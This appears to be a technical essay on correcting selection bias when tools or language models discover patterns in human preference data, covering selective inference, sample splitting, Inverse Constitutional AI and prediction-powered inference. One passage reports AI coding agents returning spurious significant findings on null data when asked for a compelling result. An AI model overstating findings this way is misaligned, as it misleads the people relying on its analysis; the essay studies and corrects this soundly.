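The paper reports no control in which the same number of other labels were flipped. Flipping 1,000 labels at random would show whether the choice of pairs mattered. It almost certainly did, because the two LMArena releases have about 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, going by their names, and random flips would mostly hit pairs unrelated to safety. A stricter control would flip the labels on 1,000 pairs found by searching for phrases such as "I can't assist with that". If the safety score rose just as much, the SAE would still have helped reveal the problem, but developers wouldn't need it to fix the data.

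The same flips also changed LMArena's ranking of models. When Movva and colleagues recomputed the ratings with 1,000 labels reversed, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. Since so few labels can change the ratings this much, it was sensible to flip only the pairs where the feature was strongest. Many pairs where it was weaker seem to contain no explicit refusal, and flipping their labels could reward evasive answers to harmless questions.

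## How large is the top-ranked pattern? Correcting for having picked it

To see how much luck can inflate the top effects in a ranked table like WIMHF's, suppose a discovery tool tests 100 features, each active in 400 pairs. It estimates each feature's change in win rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, ranks the features by absolute effect size, and reports the top ten. Suppose also that annotators don't care about any of the features, so every true effect is zero.

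The table will still look impressive. If the estimates are independent, the top effect will average about 14 points, and the ten effects in the table will average about 10. The top effect will be significant at the 0.05 level 99.4% of the time. On new pairs, all ten effects would average zero.

Each estimate is the true effect plus an error. For a feature picked in advance, the error is as likely to be positive as negative. But a feature is more likely to reach the top of the table when its error makes the effect look bigger, so the estimates in the top ten tend to be too large, a bias called the winner's curse.

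Picking the top-ranked pattern distorts its estimate less when true effects are large, because luck then has less influence on the ranking. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reports simulations of ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the winner among several candidates. The intervals contained the winner's true value in under 1% of datasets when no candidate had a real effect, 78% when the effects were moderate, and 89% when they were strong.

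### The p-value, given that the tool reported the feature

Selective inference is a family of methods that stay valid when the same data are used to choose a question and to test it. One of them, conditional selective inference, calculates a p-value by comparing a result only with the chance results that the tool would also have reported, rather than with everything chance could have produced, as an ordinary p-value does.

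The simplest selection rule is a cutoff. For example, the tool might report a feature only if its z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) has an absolute value above 1.96. Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference after selection on randomized p-values*, call this by its traditional name, the file drawer problem, which refers to unreported results being left in a drawer.

If a feature has no effect, its z-score follows a standard normal distribution, and 5% of that distribution lies beyond ±1.96. The tool discards everything in between. The reported z-scores therefore follow a truncated normal distribution, which consists of the two tails scaled up by a factor of 20 so that their total probability is 1:

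$$P(|Z| \ge z \mid |Z| > 1.96) = \frac{P(|Z| \ge z)}{P(|Z| > 1.96)} = \frac{2\,(1 - \Phi(z))}{0.05}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. For an observed z-score of 2.5, the numerator is 0.0124 and the conditional p-value is about 0.25. For 3.5, the numerator is 0.00047 and the conditional p-value is about 0.009. A z-score of 2.5 is therefore unremarkable, since about a quarter of the null features that pass the cutoff have a z-score at least that extreme. A feature needs a z-score of about 3.02 to reach a conditional p-value of 0.05.

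The same reasoning gives a corrected effect size. If the true effect is $\mu$ standard errors, the density of a reported z-score is

$$f(z \mid \text{reported}) = \frac{\phi(z - \mu)}{\Phi(-1.96 - \mu) + 1 - \Phi(1.96 - \mu)}, \qquad |z| > 1.96$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density and the denominator is the probability that the tool reports the feature at all. The value of $\mu$ that makes the observed z-score most likely is a natural corrected estimate. The 95% confidence interval contains every $\mu$ for which the observed z-score falls in the middle 95% of this distribution. With a standard error of 5 points, the results are:

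| | z-score of 2.5 | z-score of 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported effect, in points | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Corrected estimate | 5.7 | 16.6 |
| Ordinary 95% interval | 2.7 to 22.3 | 7.7 to 27.3 |
| Conditional 95% interval | −2.1 to 21.7 | 3.7 to 27.3 |

The correction more than halves the weaker effect but hardly changes the stronger one. A true effect of around 17 points would nearly always pass the cutoff, so passing it is little evidence that luck inflated the estimate.

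A top-ten table has no cutoff fixed in advance. A feature gets in by beating the eleventh-ranked feature, whose z-score is random. For a single winner, Neufeld and colleagues describe handling this by also conditioning on the runner-up's value, which makes the cutoff a known number. For a top ten ranked by size, with independent estimates, the conditional p-value is then the feature's ordinary p-value divided by the eleventh feature's. In the example where every effect is zero, the eleventh p-value is typically about 0.11, so a top feature with a p-value of 0.006 would have a conditional p-value of about 0.055.

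This corrects each feature for having made the list, but not for there being ten of them. If all ten are null, the chance that at least one gets a conditional p-value below 0.05 is still 40%. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions the usual remedy, a Bonferroni correction across the winners.

### What the alternatives assume and what they cost

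Other methods can give a valid interval for a feature selected using the data. The table shows the width of each method's 95% interval for the feature with a z-score of 3.5.

| Method | Width, in points | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval | 19.6 | The analyst chose the feature in advance |
| Conditional interval | 23.6 | A selection rule written as a formula |
| Sample splitting, half and half | 27.7 | Two independent halves |
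| Data thinning, half and half | 27.7 | Nearly normal estimates with known standard errors |
| Simultaneous intervals | 34.8 | A complete list of the 100 candidates |

Testing on held-out pairs is also called sample splitting. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of pairs, so testing on half of them makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. Katsuoka, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Statistical Test for Rationally Expressible Algorithms by Selective Inference*, point out that the search also uses only half the data, so it may pick different features than it would with all of it.

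Together these drawbacks can be substantial. Suppose a feature has a true effect of 15 points, or three standard errors in the full data. The conditional test with the 1.96 cutoff reports and confirms it about 49% of the time. With splitting, the feature has to pass 1.96 in both halves, which happens about 32% of the time.

Splitting works with any selection rule, including a hunch, and the loss of precision matters less when data are plentiful. The standard error rises from 1 point to 1.4 for a feature active in 10,000 pairs, and from 10 to 14 for one active in 100. The halves must be independent, however. In simulations by Katsuoka and colleagues, splitting produced too many false positives when neighbouring observations were correlated. With preference data, it is therefore safer to put all of an annotator's pairs in the same half, along with all the pairs that share a prompt.

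Data thinning splits the estimates instead of the pairs. For an estimate $Y$ with standard error $\sigma$, the analyst draws random noise $\zeta$ with standard deviation $\sigma/2$ and computes

$$Y_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + \zeta, \qquad Y_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y - \zeta$$

If $Y$ is normal, these two pieces are independent. Doubling each gives two estimates of the same effect, both with a standard error of $1.4\sigma$. For an estimate of 12.5 points and a noise draw of 1.5, the doubled pieces are 15.5 and 9.5. The analyst ranks the features by the first estimate alone and reports the second. If the features' estimates are correlated, their noise draws must have the same correlations.

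Thinning divides every feature's evidence exactly in half, whereas a random split might put most of a rare feature's pairs on one side. Thinning can also work from published estimates when the underlying pairs are unavailable. Perry and Witten have a version that needs only p-values. It takes the square root of each p-value, then creates a second number by multiplying that root by a random number between 0 and 1. A coin toss decides which of the two to use for selection and which for testing. If the null hypothesis is true and the original p-value is exactly calibrated, the two numbers are independent and valid p-values. Perry and Witten prove that, for the file drawer problem, this procedure has the same overall power as the exact conditional test.

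Thinning depends on assuming the right distribution for the data. A single preference label is a yes-or-no outcome, which Neufeld and colleagues note no method can thin, so an analyst would have to thin an estimate based on many pairs. They also tested thinning on gene-expression data from cells of a single type, where they expected no real differences. The p-values were still somewhat too small, probably because the data didn't follow the assumed distributions. Thinning is also random, so two analysts with different draws may report different features.

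Data carving searches part of the data, as splitting does, but then tests on all of it, conditional on what the search found. It is strictly more powerful than splitting because it also uses the information that the search left unused in its part of the data. But the analyst has to derive a new distribution for each selection rule, and little software exists for this.

Simultaneous intervals are wide enough that, with 95% probability, all 100 contain their true values, so they remain valid for whichever features a reader picks, for any reason. With a Bonferroni correction, each interval extends 3.48 standard errors on either side instead of 1.96. WIMHF suits this approach because it fixes its features without seeing the labels and has at most 32 per dataset, which reduces the multiplier to 3.16. A tool that keeps writing new descriptions after seeing the labels has no complete list of descriptions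 to correct for.

Simultaneous intervals also give weaker assurance about the particular feature that won. Neufeld and colleagues simulated datasets in which one candidate had a true effect of four standard errors and the rest had none. The Bonferroni-corrected 90% intervals contained the winner's true effect 98% of the time. Coverage fell to 81% when the wrong candidate won, which happened in about 9% of datasets, judging from their figures. They prefer conditional methods because the analyst would otherwise tend to be overconfident about the effect when the choice was wrong.

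### Why the selection rule has to be a formula

To calculate a conditional p-value, the analyst has to know which other datasets would have led to the same selection. For the 1.96 cutoff, these are the datasets whose test statistic falls in either tail beyond the cutoff. For more complicated procedures, an expert has to derive the set separately for each algorithm. Neufeld and colleagues consider the method unsuitable when someone explored the data informally and kept no record.

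Katsuoka and colleagues automated much of this work in August 2026 with a program called AutoSI. The user writes the selection algorithm as ordinary numerical code. AutoSI varies the estimated effect under test while holding the rest of the data fixed, and expresses every quantity in the algorithm as a ratio of polynomials in that effect. Whenever the algorithm compares two quantities, AutoSI solves for the effect values at which the outcome would change. It repeats this over the whole range to find every value that would have led to the same selection. A normal distribution truncated to those values gives an exact p-value.

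AutoSI can handle a version of the lasso (a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero) that tunes itself by cross-validation, which exact methods previously could not. In simulations, its false positive rate stayed at about 5%, and it had more power than the other valid methods tested. On samples of 100 observations from seven real datasets, it also found more significant features than a Bonferroni correction did. Its rate was 84% on one dataset, compared with 65% for Bonferroni, and 50% on another, compared with 30%, though nobody knows which of those findings are true.

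AutoSI covers only deterministic algorithms that use basic arithmetic, make every decision by comparing numbers, and always finish. It also assumes normally distributed noise with a known covariance. Preference labels are binary, so even a simple ranking of features by logistic regression would get an approximate guarantee at best. *Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends exact methods to data that an algorithm gathered adaptively, but it too requires normal noise and piecewise linear steps.

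A language model that reads preference pairs and picks out "interesting" features is much further outside these limits. It usually chooses its words partly at random, and even without that randomness, its internal calculations include exponentials, which AutoSI can't represent. There is also no obvious way to vary one effect smoothly when the input is text with binary labels.

Running the model again may still give an estimate of the correction for a selector like this. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave simulated data with no real effects to four AI agents that analyse data by writing code, and asked them for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported significant results between 54% and 98% of the time.

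Their correction reruns the agent on random subsamples of the data and counts how often it chooses the same analysis again. It then multiplies the original p-value $p$ by a ratio:

$$p_{\text{corrected}} = p \times \frac{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis} \mid \text{its p-value is at most } p)}{P(\text{agent chooses the analysis})}$$

The 1.96 cutoff is a special case in which the ratio is 20, because a null feature is certain to appear in the report if its p-value is below 0.05 but has only a 5% chance of appearing overall. The ratio can be much smaller for an agent whose choices depend less on significance. In an application to data on immigration and support for welfare, an agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. In simulations, the correction brought the false positive rate close to 5%.

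These experiments concern statistical analyses in economics and social science, and the method would probably work less well for pattern discovery. It requires the agent to choose the same analysis often enough to count, and Gunsilius and colleagues acknowledge that a request such as "find me something interesting" may scatter the agent's choices too widely. Discovery tools tend to make that kind of request. The method also needs many reruns, and it corrects one p-value at a time without giving an interval for the effect size. Sample splitting is usually more practical when a language model chooses the patterns.

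### When the intervals are too wide to use

Conditional intervals can be useless even when the selection rule is a simple formula. Suppose a table ranks features by signed effect, with the strongest preference *for* something first. The winner's effect is 13.75 points (z = 2.75) and the runner-up's is 13.5 points (z = 2.70). The 95% conditional interval for the winner runs from −355 to +16 points, even though a win rate can't change by more than 100 points.

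The lower limit is absurd because the method can use only the margin by which the feature came first. A feature with a hugely negative true effect would almost never come first, but if it did, it would most likely win by a tiny margin, as this one did. If the table ranked features by size and ignored the sign, the interval for the same near-tie would be about −3 to +16, because a feature with a hugely negative effect would then have come first with a negative estimate.

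With some selection rules, conditional intervals are often infinitely wide. *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals* (2025) reports 1,000 simulations of conditional intervals after a lasso on 100 observations. The lasso selected nothing in 274 simulations, and at least one interval was infinitely wide in 571 of the other 726. In *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups*, Hoff and Tokdar (2025) prove that in their setting every method with a conditional guarantee produces intervals with infinite expected width.

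An average can hide how much the widths vary. *Selective inference for pruned interaction trees with known unequal variances* (2026) compares conditional intervals with sample splitting for subgroups that a tree algorithm found in simulated trials. For the tree's first split, with 100 observations, the median interval width was 2.2 for the conditional method and 2.4 for sample splitting. For splits deep in the tree, with 400 observations, the median was 8.2 for the conditional method and 2.3 for sample splitting, and a tenth of the conditional intervals were wider than 47.

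Part of the trouble comes from conditioning on more than necessary. A simplified version of AutoSI, which requires the algorithm to repeat every intermediate step and not just reach the same selection, reduced the rate of significant findings from 84% to 4%. *Pseudo-marginal Sampling for Selective Inference* (2026) conditions only on which features the lasso selected, without also fixing its settings and the signs of the coefficients, and gains power when the effects are strong. Conditioning on less can't remove the problem of a near-tie, though.

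The more complete solution is to add some randomness to the selection. In the method that Bakshi and colleagues propose, a set of winners $E$ is drawn with a probability that rises steeply with its total score $s_E$:

$$P(E) \propto \exp(s_E / \tau)$$

A smaller $\tau$ makes the choice closer to picking the top-ranked pattern. Because the analyst chose this formula, they can compute the probability of the selection exactly for any data. The selected pattern's estimate then follows a normal distribution reweighted by that probability, with no sharp cutoff at the runner-up's value.

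Bakshi and colleagues compared their intervals with the older kind in simulations that selected the top three candidates. With normal data, the older intervals were 452.5% longer when the candidates were close together and 98.9% longer when they were well separated. With paired comparisons between players, under a Bradley-Terry model that allows draws, the older intervals were 101.5% longer for close candidates and 29.6% longer for well-separated ones. Intervals from sample splitting were similar in length to the new ones, but splitting led to worse selections.

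Of these tests, the paired comparisons are the closest to preference data, although they rank competitors, as LMArena ranks models, rather than features of responses. The method should also work for features if their estimated effects are close to normal. The tool has to use it from the start, because the guarantee depends on drawing the winners at random, so the method can't correct a published table of the ten largest effects. The random selection will also sometimes leave out a feature that narrowly belonged in the top ten.

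Another response is to accept a weaker guarantee. Hoff and Tokdar offer intervals that are correct on average over all the winners a procedure might pick, and Neufeld and colleagues accept that this may be more realistic when a conditional guarantee would leave almost no power. *Valuing Winners* (2026) argues, for randomized experiments in general, that whether an average guarantee is enough depends on the decision. A team can use one to learn how much its discovery tool overestimates winners across many datasets, but a developer about to relabel thousands of refusals needs an interval that is reliable for the refusal feature itself.

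## Principles written by a language model that sees the labels

Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI) shows a language model which response the annotators chose and asks it for principles that would explain the choice, whereas WIMHF keeps those choices out of its search. Using the choices focuses ICAI's search on differences that might matter to annotators. However, a language model can find a plausible reason for almost any choice, including a random one.

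### From labelled pairs to a constitution

In Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles (the constitution), and a language model judges responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the other direction. They start with preference pairs and look for a short constitution that lets a language model reproduce as many of the original choices as possible. Their algorithm has five steps:

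1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the winner marked, and proposes several principles that would justify the choice.
2. A clustering algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The program keeps one random principle from each cluster.
4. A language model acting as annotator applies each remaining principle to the pairs. It votes for one response or marks the principle as not relevant.
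5. The program compares the votes with the labels. It drops principles that don't help or that are relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes, and keeps the top few.

For the two answers about rice, the model might propose "select the response that uses a list", "select the friendlier response" and "select the response that mentions reheating". All three fit the annotator's choice, but a single pair can't show which mattered, if any did. The fourth step is supposed to determine this by checking whether each principle also predicts the choices in other pairs.

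### Explaining coin flips

The first step would produce a full set of principles even if every label were random. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for this step. The prompt marks one response as preferred and the other as rejected, asks for principles explaining why, and does not allow the answer that there was no clear reason.

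Testing the principles on the same pairs the model saw when it wrote them won't reliably remove the false ones, because of the winner's curse. If 100 independent principles each applied to 40 pairs with random labels, the best one would match the labels on about 70% of its pairs. A Bonferroni correction for 100 tests isn't enough, since the model would have written different principles if the labels had been different.

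Findeis and colleagues avoided the problem on AlpacaEval, a dataset of responses to instructions, by writing constitutions from 65 pairs and testing them on 65 others. GPT-4o already agreed with most of these labels without a constitution, which left little room for improvement, so they repeated the experiment with every label flipped. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the flipped labels without a constitution and 66% with one written from flipped training pairs. This is good evidence that the principles capture information in the labels that applies to new pairs. With the same constitutions, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing, so the result also depends on the model that applies them.

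In some other experiments, Findeis and colleagues had too few pairs to hold any out for testing. They wrote "personal constitutions" for two users of Chatbot Arena (the earlier name of LMArena) from nine and twelve labels, then tested them on the same labels. Each constitution worked better for its own user than for the other, which they took as a sign that it had captured individual differences. But overfitting would produce the same result. If nine labels were coin flips and 50 independent principles applied to all nine pairs, there would be a 99% chance that at least one principle matched seven or more labels. Findeis and colleagues say they only wanted to explain these particular labels. That is a fair defence of a summary, but not of a constitution meant to personalise future answers.

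Another experiment used 30 PRISM pairs in which annotators from one region had preferred a response from the model Mistral-7b. The resulting constitutions suggested that this group likes concise answers. The choice of pairs is a bigger problem here than the missing split, because Mistral-7b won every pair, and any trait that distinguishes its responses from those of other models will therefore look like a preference. The experiment would also need pairs that Mistral-7b lost to separate the group's preferences from the model's traits.

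Their study of biases is much more convincing. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the worrying ones by hand, and tested those on about 13,000 pairs. A principle favouring numbered lists matched 73% of the choices it applied to on AlpacaEval, 62% on Chatbot Arena and 72% on PRISM. None of the original 1,000 pairs came from AlpacaEval. They don't say whether the test excluded the original pairs from the other two datasets, but those pairs would make up at most a tenth of each, too few to explain the results.

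With a label-aware tool, the model can write principles and the analyst can filter, rank and rewrite them using the same pairs. But the effect sizes and p-values should come from held-out pairs not used in any of those steps.

Clifford and colleagues ran ICAI on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM with six sets of models, each time choosing 30 principles to maximise the accuracy of a majority vote on the training pairs. The vote matched 69.5% of training labels but only 60.7% of test labels, so it lost almost half of its advantage over guessing. In the run with DeepSeek v3.1 on AlpacaEval, the chosen principles had an average accuracy of 88.0% on training pairs and 59.4% on test pairs. The median principle in that run applied to only about two of the 520 training pairs, so a perfect score was easy to get. ICAI's usual 10% relevance rule would have excluded that principle.

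### One constitution, several decision rules

A list of principles doesn't settle what to do when two of them conflict. Clifford and colleagues therefore distinguish three roles: a discoverer proposes principles, an annotator applies each one to a pair, and an executor combines the results into a decision. The executor can be a language model that reads all the principles and judges the pair, or a simple rule such as a majority vote over the annotator's results.

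With the same principles, the judge and the majority vote picked the same response in 73.4% of test pairs. Given their accuracies (64.5% for the judge and 60.7% for the vote), they would have agreed on about 53% if their errors were independent. So the principles, or something else the judge and the vote share, make them agree more often, but more than a quarter of the decisions still depend on the method used to combine the principles.

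Clifford and colleagues suspect that the judge does better partly because it fills gaps with its own preferences. The AlpacaEval results support this, since GPT-4o could match most labels there without a constitution. Clifford and colleagues don't report how their judges perform without one, so it is unclear how much of the 64.5% comes from the principles.

The same uncertainty affects Clifford and colleagues' comparison of two PRISM constitutions, which scored 65.7% and 66.0% on test pairs despite having very different contents. DeepSeek's list favours responses that show understanding of the user's concern and discuss relationships, while GPT-4o-mini's favours responses that invite the user to say more and give practical advice about cashflow. They chose these runs because the scores were so close, so the example shows that different explanations can fit equally well but doesn't show how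 often this happens. The scores might also be similar because the judge made little use of either list.

Models also disagree about individual principles. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair, they voted for the same response 72.2% of the time with the original principles and 73.0% with the refined principles described below. (The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its detailed results give 72.2%.) When one model applied the original principles twice, its votes agreed 80.5% of the time. About 70% of the disagreement between models therefore also appears when a single model repeats the task, although Clifford and colleagues emphasise the gap between models. One reason may be the prompt's instruction to be decisive and pick the better fit when uncertain, which turns near-ties into votes. Averaging several runs would reduce this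 instability, but not the differences between models.

ICAI+, the refinement that Clifford and colleagues propose, tests each principle on up to 100 labelled training pairs. It drops principles that rarely apply or are right less than about 55% of the time. If a principle's accuracy is mediocre, a language model rewrites it using examples of where the principle succeeded and failed, often by adding an exception.

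| Result on test pairs | ICAI | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Agreement between judge and majority vote | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Agreement between models on votes | 72.2% | 73.0% |

Rewriting a principle to fit its failures can add overfitting, but the refinement seems to have reduced overfitting overall. The majority vote's drop from training to test pairs shrank from 8.8 points to 5.6.

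However, principles that predict better may be less useful. One refined principle favours "the most correct and complete essential information, unless excessive detail obscures accuracy". This gives a developer little to act on, though most people would agree with it. A principle about bullet points predicts fewer choices but is easier to check.

### What a count of significant features shows

Movva and colleagues compared ICAI with WIMHF on five datasets. For each dataset, they entered each method's top ten features in a separate regression that adjusted for length. Of WIMHF's 50 features, 43 were significant, compared with 28 of ICAI's. When they put both methods' features into the same regression, 34 of WIMHF's and 21 of ICAI's were significant.

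These counts favor varied features, because a feature is significant in such a regression only if it adds information that the others don't provide. Ten strong but overlapping features could score worse than ten weaker, distinct ones. Avoiding repetition is useful in a discovery tool, but the count doesn't measure effect sizes or whether the descriptions are true. The count also depends on details of the analysis. In a similar regression elsewhere in the paper, 47 of WIMHF's 50 features were significant. On PKU-SafeRLHF, ICAI came out ahead in the combined regression, eight to four.

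The comparison also favors WIMHF because its features enter the regression as the autoencoder's numerical values, while ICAI's principles enter as a language model's noisier marks. WIMHF's average fidelity is 0.33. At that fidelity, if a feature has a z-score of 6, marks based on its description would have a z-score of about 2, assuming they are related to the choice only through that feature. A fairer test would have a language model mark the pairs using both methods' descriptions.

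The result shows that WIMHF's numerical features contain more distinct information about choices than ICAI's marks do, but not that WIMHF's sentences are more accurate. ICAI's omissions are a better argument for WIMHF, because none of ICAI's principles for LMArena reflected the votes against refusals or the preference for Markdown formatting.

### The annotating model as a measuring instrument

ICAI measures every principle with an annotating model, so that model's errors affect all the results. In the study of biases, a principle favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" matched 57.1% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena, and one favouring the response that "is more concise and structured" matched 42.9%. Each principle applied to more than 95% of pairs, and the two figures add up to 100%, so the annotator was probably just picking the longer response for the first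 principle and the shorter one for the second. If so, the figures show that people tended to choose longer responses, but not that they liked excessive length.

Errors in the marks can weaken an association, create one or reverse it. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether people prefer the friendlier response, and a model marks the friendlier one in each of 1,000 pairs. In every row of this table, the model is right about 80% of the time:

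| Effect of the errors | Friendlier response really wins | Marks correct when it won | Marks correct when it lost | Marked response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken | 60% | 80% | 80% | 56% |
| Create | 50% | 90% | 70% | 60% |
| Reverse | 55% | 70% | 90% | 43% |

The model's marks can create an association where none exists, as in the row where the friendlier response actually wins half the time. The model correctly marks that response as friendlier in 450 of the 500 pairs it won. In 150 of the 500 pairs that the friendlier response lost, the model wrongly marks the winner instead. The response marked as friendlier therefore wins 600 of the 1,000 pairs, although friendliness makes no difference.

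The model can make such errors without seeing the labels. If it tends to rate well-organised answers as friendlier, and people prefer well-organised answers, it will too often mark the preferred answer as the friendlier one. It will too often mark the rejected answer as friendlier if it mistakes flattery for friendliness and people dislike flattery. Marking more pairs makes the figure more precise but doesn't correct the error.

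Highly accurate labels can still produce misleading confidence intervals. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a regression on labels that were 90% accurate. The nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

*Large Language Model Hacking* measured the problem on real texts, with 18 models, 37 annotation tasks from social science and 2,361 hypotheses. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. The researchers tested each hypothesis with human labels and again with a model's labels. GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed 32% of the differences that the human labels showed. They reversed the direction in another 4%. Random labels produced false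 differences in only 8% of cases, which suggests that GPT-4o's errors were systematic.

These figures somewhat overstate the danger, since they include cases where a p-value moved only slightly across 0.05. Newer models are probably better annotators than the 2024 and 2025 models tested, but they may not solve the problem, because accuracy accounted for less than a tenth of the explained variation in errors. In that study, the model's labels were the outcome in the regression, whereas in preference data they are the predictor. This makes no difference in a simple two-by-two comparison, because the odds ratio is the same whichever variable is the outcome.

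### Correcting the estimate with human marks

An analyst can correct for these errors by having people mark the feature in a random sample of the pairs. They should judge which response is friendlier, not which one they prefer, and they shouldn't know which response won.

Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, study a correction that suits preference data well, because it works when a model supplies the predictor. It is called Predict-Then-Debias. The analyst estimates the effect from the model's marks on the large set of pairs, then adjusts it by the difference between human and model results on the small set:

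$$\hat\theta = \hat\theta_{\text{model, large}} + \left(\hat\theta_{\text{human, small}} - \hat\theta_{\text{model, small}}\right)$$

Suppose people mark the friendlier response in 500 of 10,000 pairs, chosen at random. On the other 9,500, the response the model marks as friendlier wins 60% of the time. On the 500, the model's choice wins 61% of the time and the people's choice wins 51%. The model's marks therefore seem to inflate the win rate by 10 points, so the corrected estimate is 60 + (51 − 61) = 50%.

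How much the model adds to the 500 human marks depends on how good it is. The human marks alone give a standard error of about 2.2 points. Adding a model that is right 80% of the time, with errors that favour winners as in the table, reduces this to 2.0, as about 120 more human marks would. A model with 95% accuracy and balanced errors reduces it to about 1.1 points, as if people had marked about 2,000 pairs. Kluger and colleagues also weight the model's marks, using a weight estimated from the data, which lowers the 2.0 to about 1.8. If the marks are uninformative, the weight is close to zero and including them does almost no harm.

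The correction is a form of prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the framework and proved that its confidence intervals are valid however bad the model's predictions are. A later version, *PPI++* (2023), adapts to the quality of the predictions so that poor ones don't widen the intervals. But Kluger and colleagues warn that *PPI++* can lose its guarantee when the model supplies a predictor variable, because the function it minimises may no longer be convex.

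Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, is for cases where the model supplies the outcome. It could test whether one chatbot's responses are friendlier than another's, for example. Each text gets a corrected value

$$\tilde Y = g + \frac{R}{\pi}(Y - g)$$

where $g$ is the predicted label, $Y$ is the human label, $R$ is 1 if a person labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability of choosing that text for human labelling. If people label 5% of texts at random, each error they find counts 20 times, to stand in for the errors in texts that nobody checked. The method needs no assumption about the model's accuracy, but the analyst must know $\pi$, and it must be above zero for every text.

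Random sampling is therefore essential. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) tested prediction-powered inference with deliberately unrepresentative human samples. The corrected estimates had larger errors than the human samples alone, whatever share of the data came from humans. The study predicted experiment results rather than annotating texts, but an analyst who sends only the difficult pairs to human readers, without adjusting for that selection, would break the same assumption.

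According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), intervals become too narrow if an analyst uses the same data to train the predicting model and to correct it. By the same reasoning, an analyst who uses human marks to choose an annotating model or improve its prompt should collect a fresh sample of marks for the correction.

Corrections have had mixed results in practice. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) found that design-based supervised learning worked well on some datasets, but on a misinformation dataset it did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, 100 human labels alone gave a false positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Correction methods also reduced false positives, but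 they missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real effects than the uncorrected mixtures. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone gave the best balance of errors, probably because the models were too inaccurate on many of these tasks to add much.

At 500 human marks per principle, checking a constitution of 30 principles would take 15,000 judgments. It makes more sense to collect marks only for the few principles that a developer might act on, such as one that would lead to relabelling data.

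## Replication on held-out pairs, then editing the text: the UNMASK pipeline

An analyst doesn't need to correct a language model's marks if ordinary code can detect the pattern. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) have a language model write each candidate pattern as a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. They test the pattern on two separate parts of the data, then edit it out of the text to see whether a trained model's prediction changes. Most of their results concern text classifiers, and they ran only the discovery and testing stages on preference data.

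### Patterns written as code

The main example is natural language inference. A classifier reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In MNLI, the standard training dataset, contradictory hypotheses contain words like "no" and "never" unusually often. This well-known flaw lets a classifier guess "contradiction" from one word without comparing the sentences.

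Ravuru and Srivastava gave GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI examples without labels, in batches of 40, and asked for up to five superficial patterns per batch. For the pattern "negation words in hypothesis", GPT-4o wrote a rule that returns true if the hypothesis contains any word from a list that includes "no", "never" and "didn't". Qwen3-32B checked the rules for mistakes, and the pipeline merged near-duplicates. This cut the 625 candidates to 172.

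Code gives the same answer every time and takes very little compute to run, but it may not match its description. On a dataset of film reviews, GPT-4o described one rule as detecting "favorite" in a negative context. The rule treats the letters "no" anywhere in the review as negative context, so words like "know" and "another" count. Nearly every long review meets that condition, which probably explains why the rule was associated with positive reviews.

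Rules also can't express patterns that depend on meaning, as Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge. A rule could detect the word "sustainability" in a response, but not whether the topic was relevant to the prompt.

GPT-4o was probably trained on papers about MNLI's flaws, so even with the labels hidden, finding those flaws again is only weak evidence that it would find unknown flaws in a new dataset.

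### Testing each pattern twice

The pipeline randomly assigns 70% of the examples to a discovery set and 30% to a validation set, keeping the mix of labels the same. It then counts how often each rule is true for each label. For negation words, the published rates imply approximately these counts in the 1,500 validation examples:

| | Contradiction | Other labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation word in hypothesis | 158 | 139 | 297 |
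| No negation word | 342 | 861 | 1,203 |
| Total | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |

With a negation word, the odds of a contradiction are 158 to 139, or 1.14. Without one, they are 342 to 861, or 0.40. The odds ratio compares the two:

$$\frac{158/139}{342/861} = 2.86$$

The share of contradictions rises from 28% to 53%, slightly less than double, so the odds ratio of 2.86 does not mean "nearly three times as likely". An odds ratio of 1 would mean no association.

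Fisher's exact test treats the row and column totals as fixed and calculates how often chance would produce a table at least this uneven. If negation were unrelated to the label, about 99 of the 297 examples with a negation word would be contradictions, with a standard deviation of about 7. The actual count of 158 is eight standard deviations higher, so chance is an implausible explanation.

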